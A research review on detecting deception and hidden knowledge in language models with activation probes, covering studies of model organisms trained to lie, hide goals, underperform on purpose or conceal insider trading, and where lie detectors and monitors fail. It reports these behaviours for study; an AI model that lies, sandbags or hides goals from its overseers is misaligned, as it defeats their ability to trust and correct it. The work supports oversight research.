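Two methods did worse. They need no labels, so an overseer can also train them on the hard and untrustworthy cases. When Mallen and colleagues did this, the share of the gap recovered by contrast-consistent search fell from 54% to 15%, even though the extra cases should have helped. The share recovered by a related method, which looks for the direction in which the two versions of a question differ most, fell from 54% to 36%. However, both methods rarely switched to following the model's false answers, so their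 scores on the training questions better predicted their performance elsewhere.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) later repeated the experiment in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, using Mamba, a language model without a transformer's attention step. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions again did well on Bob's hard ones, with AUROCs above 0.70.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* tested transfer between subjects, using 18 sets of questions and Llama-2-13b-chat. Of the probes on middle and later layers, 36% reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the new subject. The probe that transferred best averaged 93%. These percentages make transfer look better than it is, because if the best directly trained probe is right 90% of the time on a two-choice task, guessing reaches 56% of its accuracy. Supervised methods again seemed to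 do better than unsupervised ones.

All 18 sets contain questions that people have already answered, so the comparison provides little evidence about facts that people get wrong. Its check against common misconceptions suggests that most of the better probes detect more than whether a statement sounds likely, but in the comments on the post, the author doubts that this check can distinguish what is true from what people think.

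### Why the quirky models were easier to read

Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe trained on Alice's questions might follow either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. Jayabahu's ally trials have the same ambiguity. Mallen and colleagues' probes mostly followed the correct answer, while Jayabahu's ally-trained probes often did not. Much of the difference seems to come from the layer. Probes on the middle layers of the quirky models usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes also read the true bit correctly at earlier layers. On the reward-trained Gemma model, they were still accurate at layer 16 but deteriorated at around layer 24 of 42.

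Mallen and colleagues therefore propose choosing the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as at its best layer, judged only on the type of question it was trained on. An overseer could follow this rule without any labels for hard or deceptive cases. However, they arrived at the rule partly by seeing which layers worked for Bob, which required having his correct answers.

The rule may also fail when the model has to work the fact out. In one run of Jayabahu's inferred-bit game on Gemma, the ally-trained probe scored between 0.374 and 0.551 on rival trials at every layer tested, so choosing a different layer would not have helped. That model answered only 73% of ally trials correctly, which may account for some of the failure. But in a similar run, a probe trained on both contexts scored 1.000, so the information was extractable at about the depth where the ally-trained probe failed.

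Neither experiment tests the human simulator directly. In both, the alternative to the truth is the model's own false answer, which an overseer can at least see. The labels for Alice's hard questions were correct, and the probes trained only on easy questions were not exposed to a labeller whose judgement became unreliable as the questions got harder. A closer test would need a model that represents both the right answer and the answer its labellers would give, including their mistakes, and training questions on which the two answers agree.

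### Raising an alarm instead

An overseer may not need the correct answer if it can tell when to distrust the model. Mallen and colleagues tested this by running a probe at every layer and recording its scores on Alice's easy questions. They then measured how far the scores for a new question fell from that pattern, allowing for how the layers normally vary together. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of about 0.94, although the detector was fitted without any of Bob's examples.

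Part of this success may come from the detector picking up the name in the prompt. On three of the tasks, the models answered Bob and Alice similarly, so there was little dishonesty to detect, but the detector still scored between 0.73 and 0.90 with the supervised probes. On nearly all the other tasks it was close to perfect. A detector like this needs no labels for deceptive cases, but it responds to anything unusual. The overseer still has to find out whether the model's answer is false.

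## How well do activation readers detect deception?

A model can give a false answer without knowing that it is false. For example, it may give the wrong date for a treaty because it learned the wrong date. Most research on detection therefore defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) notes that everyday usage usually also requires an intention to deceive. The research definition leaves out misleading statements that are true.

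### Lies that the transcript settles

Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so every study needs a rule for deciding what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact. The conversation may state the fact clearly, for example in the output of a tool the model has just used. The model may reliably give one answer under neutral conditions and a different one under pressure. Or its good performance in training may have required learning the fact.

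A careful reader can identify some lies from the transcript alone, meaning the model's visible input and output. If a test fails and the model then reports that it passed, the reader needs no access to activations to catch the lie. The transcript may not show whether a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal, because two models can give the same denial when only one of them has the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues call lies that can be identified from the transcript "contextual" and all others "introspective".

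A probe that detects contextual lies may still be useful because it takes little compute to run. But researchers can only measure what activations add to the text by testing on lies that aren't contextual, which are also the hardest to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough by themselves.

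### An early success and its correction

Much of the later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier paper's method. The researchers inserted simple factual statements as the model's replies, once after instructing it to pretend to be honest and once after instructing it to pretend to be deceptive. They then trained a linear probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They withheld the last five tokens of each reply from the probe, so it might get "The blue whale is the" without the word that makes the statement true or false, and had to rely on the effect of the instruction.

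The probe then scored replies that the model had written itself, in scenarios such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 in these scenarios. The probe caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary replies.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The described method averages the probe's scores over each reply and sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it.

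Suppose, for example, that 95 of 100 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each, with scores near 0, and the other five have ten tokens each, with scores near 1. The short replies contain only 50 of the 19,050 tokens, or about 0.3%, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed would be near 0. It would flag all five short replies, a false-positive rate of 5%. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold, the share of lies caught on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect AUROC. The original paper had warned that small changes to the method could greatly change the share of lies caught.

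A more basic problem is that such a probe may detect the instruction rather than the lie. In the secret-bit game, Jayabahu found that probes of this type could distinguish the two instructions even on inserted replies that never stated the bit. Natarajan and colleagues found that the original probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful reply from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. They suggest that the probe flags telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

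A reader could also identify many of the lies in these early tests from the transcript alone. In the insider-trading scenario, for example, the transcript contains the trade that the model later conceals.

### Models trained to lie

Lies that a model tells because of its training are closer to what auditors fear than lies it is prompted to tell. Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors built on prompted lies would catch trained ones. They first had to find models that were really lying, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence without representing it as true or false. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

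The base model can also make results harder to interpret. Llama-3.3-70B, which researchers have often used for such model organisms, wrongly confessed to four of 22 descriptions of hidden motives and trained behaviours before anyone had given it a hidden objective.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new organisms from two Qwen models that reason in writing before they reply. The organisms have seven hidden behaviours between them, such as inventing academic citations. One type believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that it should use feminine word endings. When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. They kept only lies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. For some of the organisms, they also checked that the belief affected unfamiliar tasks. In the gender organisms, the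 belief did so in 60% of cases on one base model and 78% on the other.

The researchers compared four detectors:

- a linear or small nonlinear probe trained with the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues;
- a "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie in the last message?";
- a classifier that uses the model's yes/no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions, asked after the possible lie;
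- a language model that judges the transcript, including the written reasoning.

The tests of prompted lies used trivia questions that the model answered correctly under neutral conditions, and covered 31 models with two billion to a trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Every detector except the judge did much worse on the trained model organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

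| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All the figures are medians. The instruction probe's decisions were close to chance, but it still ranked three-quarters of the pairs correctly. Much of its failure was therefore due to the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary replies to instructions.

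To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the type of lie, Cooney and colleagues gave a Qwen model without the fine-tuning the gender organisms' behaviour as a system prompt. The instruction probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.50, so it fails on this type of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its poor results on the gender organisms. This check covers only one of the hidden behaviours.

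Fine-tuning can also make a detector look better than it is. Zolfaghari (2026) found in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* that fine-tuning small models leaves a strong trace in their activations, whatever the training data contain. If a study compared lies from a fine-tuned model with honest answers from the original, a probe could therefore score well by detecting the fine-tuning rather than the lying. Cooney and colleagues avoided this comparison by taking both the lies and the honest answers from the same model organism.

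The judge scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept a lie only if the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief, and the judge read that reasoning. Its scores on prompted lies show that it depends heavily on written reasoning. On Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, which do not reason in writing before they reply, its balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60.

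This bias is hard to avoid completely. To label a statement as a lie, researchers must first establish what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. So their test can include only lies that at least one method can identify, and it will tend to favour detectors that use evidence similar to that used for the labels.

### A larger training set and wider probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues asked whether probes would generalise better with more data and more capacity. They built FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts have a lie in the final reply. Every lie is contextual or contradicts a well-known fact, so the same labels can work for any competent model.

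About three-quarters of the transcripts extend an existing conversation with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". The final reply is a lie if an honest answer is followed by "No" or a dishonest one by "Yes", so a probe cannot succeed by using only the final reply or only whether the first answer was honest. Training on both allies and rivals in Jayabahu's game follows the same principle. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The settings are mostly artificial, and other models wrote nearly all the replies used to train the probes.

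The four kinds of trained probe all read the same six layers. The linear ensemble applies a separate linear probe to each layer, at the last token only, and averages the scores. The small-network ensemble does the same but replaces the linear probes with networks of 256 hidden units.

The early-fusion covariance (EFC) probe reads every token in the final user message and reply. At each token, it joins the vectors from the six layers and compresses the result into a shorter vector. It then uses the average of these shorter vectors and how their entries vary together across tokens. For example, it can respond to two features that tend to be strong at the same tokens, even if neither is unusual by itself. It ignores the order of the tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that applies attention across the tokens and then across the layers, so it can learn which combinations of token and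 layer matter.

The main test used AI agents working on long tasks with software tools. Some had instructions to pursue a second task that the user had not asked for, and the probe had to flag the steps that served it. On most of the larger models, the four designs' AUROCs were within 0.05 of one another. They differed more on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot:

| Probe | What it reads | Trained parameters for Kimi K3 | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
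|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Last token, each layer separately | 43,000 | 0.89 |
| Small-network ensemble | Last token, each layer separately | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| EFC | All tokens of the last two messages, layers together | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial | All tokens of the last two messages, layers together | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

The two probes with the widest view did best, although both have fewer parameters than the small-network ensemble. Kimi K3 apparently spreads some of the useful evidence over several tokens or layers, so a probe that reads one token and treats each layer separately cannot combine it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested another explanation, that the advantage arises because Kimi K3 keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation. When they kept an NVIDIA model's reasoning in the same way, these two probes did not gain an advantage.

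The small-network ensemble also needed the most data. When the training set grew from about 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts, its AUROC on Kimi K3 rose by 0.175, compared with 0.007 for the linear ensemble and 0.002 for EFC. With only the smaller set, a researcher could have concluded that a nonlinear probe was worse than a linear one. EFC seems to have needed fewer examples because it combines tokens in a fixed way.

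The best probes slightly outperformed language models that were given the agent's actions without its reasoning. Their AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor, and 0.980 compared with 0.976 on a second set of tasks. The differences were larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, the EFC probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a Kimi K3 monitor. The researchers set these thresholds on the same data they used for the test, so a deployed probe could do worse. Since the text monitors also did well, these results mainly show that probes can accurately catch behaviour that leaves evidence in the text, with little compute.

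### How a follow-up question enlarges the reader

In the agent tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each step and supplied the model's reply themselves. The probe read the model's activations on this added text.

A question about honesty helps because the model then does part of the classification. At the end of an ordinary reply, the activations contain the information needed to predict the next token, which may not include a judgement about the reply's honesty. The question makes that judgement relevant, so the model may combine evidence from earlier tokens into a result that a linear probe can read from a single token. The reader then consists of the model's own layers followed by the probe, so its function class is much larger than that of a linear probe alone.

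When the weights are known, the question can add usable information about the conversation, but not mutual information. The model's own layers also added usable information in Jayabahu's queue game.

Hollinsworth and colleagues usually ran the probe twice, once with each possible reply, and took the difference. For the question "Did you respond truthfully?", the score is

f(conversation, question, "Yes") − f(conversation, question, "No"),

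where f is the probe's output. After a lie, "Yes" is false and "No" is true, so the difference should be high. If an unusual topic raises both outputs by the same amount, the subtraction cancels its effect.

A follow-up question is useful only if the model can judge what it has just done. Changing the question moved a probe's AUROC by as much as 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest Qwen model in the study, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with at least nine billion parameters. Cooney and colleagues found that "Did you lie?" gave a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.79 each for asking about honesty and truthfulness, but the best wording varied between models.

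### Lies that the text does not reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested whether probes trained on contextual lies could detect introspective ones. In one test, they took questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten and added a hint favouring another answer. In Qwen models with at least nine billion parameters, the axial probe almost perfectly distinguished replies that followed the hint from those that kept the original answer. The researchers removed the model's written reasoning and excluded replies that mentioned the hint. A reader who knows the subject could still notice many of the switched answers, because most were presumably wrong.

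Another test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often give false answers. All four probe designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Claude, an American model, labeled the answers by reading them, so a well-informed reader can identify these lies from the text. The test represents an overseer whose only text monitors share the model's gaps or biases.

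Results here also depended on the thresholds. For Kimi K3, the researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts. At those thresholds, the axial and EFC probes caught all of the model's false political answers, while the small-network ensemble caught 43% and the linear ensemble 17%. None of the four flagged an honest answer. A probe can score lies higher than honest answers and still miss most of the lies if all the scores are lower than in its calibration data.

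Hidden goals are the clearest case, because a reader cannot tell from the text whether a denial is true. Hollinsworth and colleagues used one organism of their own and seven of the Qwen organisms that Cooney and colleagues had trained. They asked each organism about its own goal, which it falsely denied having, and about the other organisms' goals, which it truthfully denied having. They then removed the written reasoning and asked, "Did you respond truthfully?"

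| Reader | Median AUROC | Median share of lies caught with at most 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.94 | 43% |
| Axial probe | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model's yes/no probabilities | 0.91 | 39% |

The axial probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 on five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on one that underperforms at mathematics. The other three probe designs had medians of 0.89 or 0.90, so the choice of function class made little difference.

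The lies and the honest denials concern different goals, so a probe could use differences in topic to separate them. A second comparison avoids this by using denials of the same goal from two model organisms, only one of which has that goal. The axial probe separated these denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Differences between the two fine-tuned models could also have helped the probe, but the first comparison doesn't have that weakness.

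The third row of the table uses no activations directly. The score is

log p("No") − log p("Yes")

for the model's reply to the question about truthfulness. A model may always answer "Yes" and still give "No" a slightly higher probability after a lie. For example, if p("No") is 2% after honest denials and 10% after false ones, the score ranks every case correctly although the model almost never confesses.

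On average, an overseer who can see output probabilities could therefore detect lies in these organisms about as well as one who trains a probe. But the two methods caught different lies. The probabilities caught 74% of the lies of the organism that treats users as women, and the probe caught 48%. On an organism that flatters people who seem to work at Anthropic, the probe caught 42% and the probabilities 7%. Using both might catch more, but Hollinsworth and colleagues do not report a combined score.

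The activation oracle received activations for every token at all 64 layers, more input than the probe received. Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly used probes because an oracle takes far more compute to run.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

Cooney and colleagues concluded that activation-based detectors degrade sharply on trained lies, while Hollinsworth and colleagues report that theirs remain accurate on most of the same organisms. Some of the disagreement is about how to measure success. The axial probe catches 40% of hidden-goal lies and passes about 98% of honest denials, so its balanced accuracy is about (0.40 + 0.98)/2 = 0.69, not far above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. The 0.69 is also generous, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set a separate threshold for each organism using its own honest answers, whereas Cooney and colleagues set theirs using ordinary text.

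The gap was wider when Hollinsworth and colleagues compared AUROCs on the same seven organisms, with a median of 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.94 for the axial probe. They then tried linear probes, also trained on FIBS, that each read one layer at the last token of the answer. In the later layers, these probes had medians between 0.74 and 0.86. The researchers calculated that reading more tokens and layers with a more flexible probe explains between 0.09 and 0.21 of the gap, depending on the layer used for comparison.

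That leaves at most about 0.11 for everything else, including the training data. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on questions about which countries famous cities are in, whereas FIBS covers many topics and kinds of conversation. But Hollinsworth and colleagues did not separate the effect of the data from the effects of other differences between the studies. With the training set fixed at 39,000 transcripts, using more FIBS families changed the average AUROC in the agent tests by at most 0.005. They did not repeat this experiment on hidden goals.

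Only the Did-You-Lie probe used a follow-up question in this comparison, so follow-up questions cannot explain the axial probe's advantage. The axial probe read the denial itself. The conversation also still contained the organism's written reasoning, which in these cases stated the hidden goal. With the reasoning removed and a follow-up question added, the axial probe's median was 0.91 over the eight organisms.

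In that second setting, the linear ensemble reached 0.90 while reading a single token. This would make sense if a follow-up question gathers the evidence in one place, so the probe doesn't need to read more tokens. But the two settings also differ in other ways, such as whether the linear probe averages over several layers, so the comparison is only suggestive. The best explanation for now is that much of the disagreement comes from how many tokens the probe reads, some from the choice of threshold, and an unknown share from the data.

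### Different lies need different evidence

A probe can also fail when the lies it was trained on differ from the lies it has to detect. The benchmark Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test this. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 responses from four models, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). The lies vary in motive and in subject, and the subjects include the outside world, the model itself and the user. Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions were close to chance on most of the datasets at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

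In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests showed that they know them. For Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's main probe had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A language model that read the transcripts did best overall but could not detect these lies, because the text doesn't show what the tested model knows.

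A successor study, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), found the same reversal in a Mistral model. The researchers trained six kinds of probe on other lies and tested them on four of the datasets. Their average AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.48. A probe that could use products of features did no better than logistic regression. In a separate test on a Gemma model, sparse autoencoder features performed about as well as the original activations. But when the researchers trained a new linear probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the average AUROC was 0.93.

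This looks like another case in which the function class contained a good reader and training failed to find it, but the 0.93 may partly reflect shortcuts. Al Zami and colleagues found that almost every lie in Llama's hazardous-question data was a statement like "I do not know the answer", while many of the honest replies were not. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916. A probe trained on this dataset could learn to detect the denial and ignore whether it was true.

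They therefore compared only replies with exactly the same words, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. They built a detector from 60 general questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they inserted the same denial, as if the model had written it. The detector is the average activation for the answerable questions minus the average for the unanswerable ones, so it needs no examples of lies.

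The detector separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not at all on the fourth. Other detectors, built from the model's average activations while it played deceptive and honest characters, mostly tracked the wording of these denials. The first detector's results are modest but direct evidence that activations can sometimes reveal a lie that the wording cannot. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the test controls for wording but not for topic.

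At a strict threshold, none of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues evaluated caught as many as half of the lies on any model. They also describe a lie-detection competition. Among the entries with access to the model's internals, the winner scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues use the same idea in their yes/no probabilities.

Natarajan and colleagues studied how specialised a deception probe has to be. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B using prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and forgery, and tested them on ten datasets. The probe trained with the original honest-or-deceptive prompt had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on separate validation data reached 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because they chose those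 probes using the test results. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

The choice of prompt explained about 71% of the variation in performance, while the subject of the training facts explained 2.5%. Adding prompts with more reasons and ways to deceive may therefore help an overseer more than adding facts from more fields. However, Cooney and colleagues found that the more varied prompts did not improve their instruction probe on average, and lowered its median balanced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.81.

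A model may have a common signal for different kinds of lie even when a probe trained on some kinds fails on others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on statements about facts, logic, fiction, definitions and ethics. Probes trained on one of these subjects worked well on the others but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two other kinds of lie. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked for false statements, so the researchers counted true ones as lies. A single linear probe trained on all of these domains did well on every one.

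That probe may have found a general signal or combined several narrower ones. Either would work for a monitor. But the researchers could make answers more accurate by pushing the activations along narrow directions, while pushing along the general direction made them slightly worse. So the model may not use the general signal to produce its answers. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports differences between what detects deception and what controls it.

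The remaining difficulty is finding a probe that transfers to a new kind of lie without labelled examples of it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on role-play lies and tested it on a small Llama model's false reports about insider trading and on its deliberate underperformance. The probe's AUROC was 0.71 on the insider-trading reports and 0.61 on the underperformance, compared with 0.94 and 0.87 for probes trained directly on those datasets.

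Restricting the role-play probe to about 15 of the main directions in the activations closed most of the gap, but finding the right directions required labelled examples from the new datasets. Yoo and Skapars then asked a language model to describe each direction and judge whether it was likely to transfer. Without new labels, the score of their probe for the false reports rose to 0.88, while the probe for underperformance reached only 0.66. Neither result covers a model trained against its monitor, which can make the monitor fail.

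## When is it justified to say that a model does not know something?

A detector that flags a lie gives the overseer something to check, but if it flags nothing, the model may have been honest or the detector may have missed a lie. Overseers still want to draw conclusions from such results. For example, a developer might want to claim that its model did not recognise a test or no longer knows how to make a weapon.

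### How the inference can fail

The usual argument is that if the model knew the fact, the reader would have found it, and since the reader found nothing, the model does not know it. This is valid, but the first premise depends on several conditions. The reader's function class has to contain a function that extracts the fact. The reader has to use a layer and token where that function works, and its training labels have to lead it to that function instead of another that fits them equally well. It needs enough examples to train on and to measure its score. The conversation also has to be one in which the model would represent the fact.

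Changing any one of these can change the result. The figures are AUROCs from BlueDot's puzzle, Jayabahu's games and the lie-detection experiments of Hollinsworth and colleagues.

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Function class | Linear probe for "country": 0.49 | Small network: 0.99 |
| Layer | Probe for the inferred bit at layer 16: about 0.5 | Later layers: 1.00 |
| Training labels | Probe for the secret bit, ally trials only: 0.01 | Ally and rival trials: 1.00 |
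| Sample size | Small-network lie detector, 39,000 transcripts: about 0.77 | 153,000 transcripts: 0.94 |
| Context | Probe for false denials of underperforming at maths: 0.63 | With an example of the behaviour in the conversation: 0.93 |

The change of context is harder to interpret than the others, because the example may have altered what the model represented.

An unrestricted method for reading activations could produce the right answer even for a model that has learned nothing. Activations identify the prompt, so a lookup table could map the activations for "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" to "George Eliot". The claim that a model does not encode something is therefore useful only if it means that methods of a stated kind cannot extract the answer unless they already contain it.

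Sometimes an overseer can show, without relying on a reader, that a model does not know something. If a researcher invented a fact after the model's training, and the fact does not follow from anything the model was given, the model cannot know it. *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes studies of model knowledge for rarely checking their conclusions against the training data. Outside auditors seldom have that data.

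### Encoding something without believing it

A model that gives a wrong answer may encode the right one but not output it, or it may not encode the right one in any form that a reasonable reader could use. A model can also encode a claim without believing it. After a model processes the sentence "The vault is empty", its activations encode that claim whether or not the model treats it as true. A model may also believe something in one context but not in another.

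A probe does not easily separate these cases. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. When a model errs by recalling something related but incorrect, its activations look much like those for a correct answer. Its activations look different when it errs without such recall. A probe meant to detect whether the model knows the answer may therefore detect only that the model is recalling something about the subject, correctly or not.

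### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

A model's answers can understate what it encodes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Inside-Out* using about 1,700 hard-to-guess questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another language model mark them right or wrong. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the list.

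They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks these candidates:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

A scoring method can be judged by how often it ranks a correct answer to a question above an incorrect one, which is like an AUROC within one question. Some scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer, or of calling it correct when asked. The internal method is a linear probe that reads the activations for the question and a candidate answer. If the probe ranks the candidates better than every output-based method, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

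One question is which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B usually answers "BMW". The candidates are two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranks the right one higher in three pairs, and asking the model whether each answer is correct does so in five. The probe does so in all eight, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

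The probe beat every output-based method for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. An overseer who relied on the model's answers would have concluded that the model did not know these facts.

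Recognising the right answer on a list is easier than producing it, so the result does not mean the model could have answered correctly. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

### Could the probe have supplied the knowledge?

A trained scorer might itself contain the knowledge that it appears to find in the model. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 other questions, mostly ones that the model could answer, so that it would learn to separate right answers from wrong ones rather than familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. They also removed overlaps with the test set, including people who appeared as a subject in one set and a spouse in the other, so the training could not have taught the probe who makes the Volvo B58.

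The probe may still have learned general clues to correctness. Both right answers to the Volvo question contain a word from the question, so a preference for such answers would rank every pair correctly without any knowledge of buses. The training examples also paired the model's most likely answer with a wrong one sampled at a setting that makes answers more random, so the probe could have learned to recognize oddities in the more random answers. A baseline given only the text would measure how much these clues help.

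Probes sometimes do no better than such baselines. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write conclusions to logical arguments, then tried to predict which conclusions were correct. Ten simple features of the visible text, including its length and format, did as well as probes or better. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, found that probes on a model's own activations predicted its correctness no better than probes on a different model's activations. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. That explanation doesn't apply to Gekhman and colleagues' ranking, which compares answers to the same question, but the wording of those answers may still contain clues to which are correct.

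A model's output probabilities can also contain information that its answer doesn't show. Villuri and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether given conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "YES" all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A linear probe for validity had an AUROC of 0.964 on forms of argument that were not in its training data. But ranking the cases by how strongly the model favoured "YES" over "NO" gave 0.887, because the model tended to favour "YES" less strongly when the conclusion was invalid. Changing only the threshold for answering "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the version with eight billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.980 for the output probabilities and 0.989 for the probe.

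An overseer who can see output probabilities should therefore check them before saying that a model does not know something or that its knowledge is hidden. But in the logic task the prompt includes the premises, so the task doesn't show that the gap would also be small for facts a model has to recall.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Unlearning is training intended to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as private data or hazardous biology. Some methods mainly change the model's outputs, for instance by penalizing unwanted answers, while others deliberately distort its internal representations. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) compares five methods, covering both kinds. Developers who say that any of these methods worked are claiming that the model no longer knows the targeted material.

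Researchers have tested claims that a model does not know something by trying to recover the knowledge. The cleanest tests change only the prompt, so the knowledge is unlikely to come from new training. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that emphasising key words in the prompt recovered about twice as much "unlearned" knowledge as repeatedly sampling answers, even though the emphasis method used only the model's most likely answer.

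*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes how changing an unlearned model's activations recovered knowledge it had supposedly lost. The researchers measured how unlearning had shifted the activations of a second model, then used that shift to steer the first. They added the same vector at a given layer for every question. One vector could hardly contain all the answers, so most of the recovered facts must have come from the model. The researchers chose the steering strength that recovered the most, so this is a worst-case estimate.

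*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports a direct search of the activations for supposedly forgotten material. The researchers trained a small decoder at every layer on part of this material and tested it on the rest. They conclude that current unlearning methods mostly make the output layer insensitive to the knowledge but leave the knowledge in the activations. Because the decoder trains on the same kind of material it is tested on, a strict version of this test would also need a control model that never saw the material. If a decoder does equally well on the control model, its answers come from its own training rather than from the model's activations.

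A single successful recovery refutes the claim that the knowledge is gone, but if a recovery fails, another method might still succeed. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying two-layer networks small enough that researchers can read the stored knowledge directly from the weights, which no one can yet do for a large language model.

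### Facts that a model was trained to withhold

Models from Chinese developers are a more natural test because they were trained to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, with more than 1,500 facts that good answers would contain. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it.

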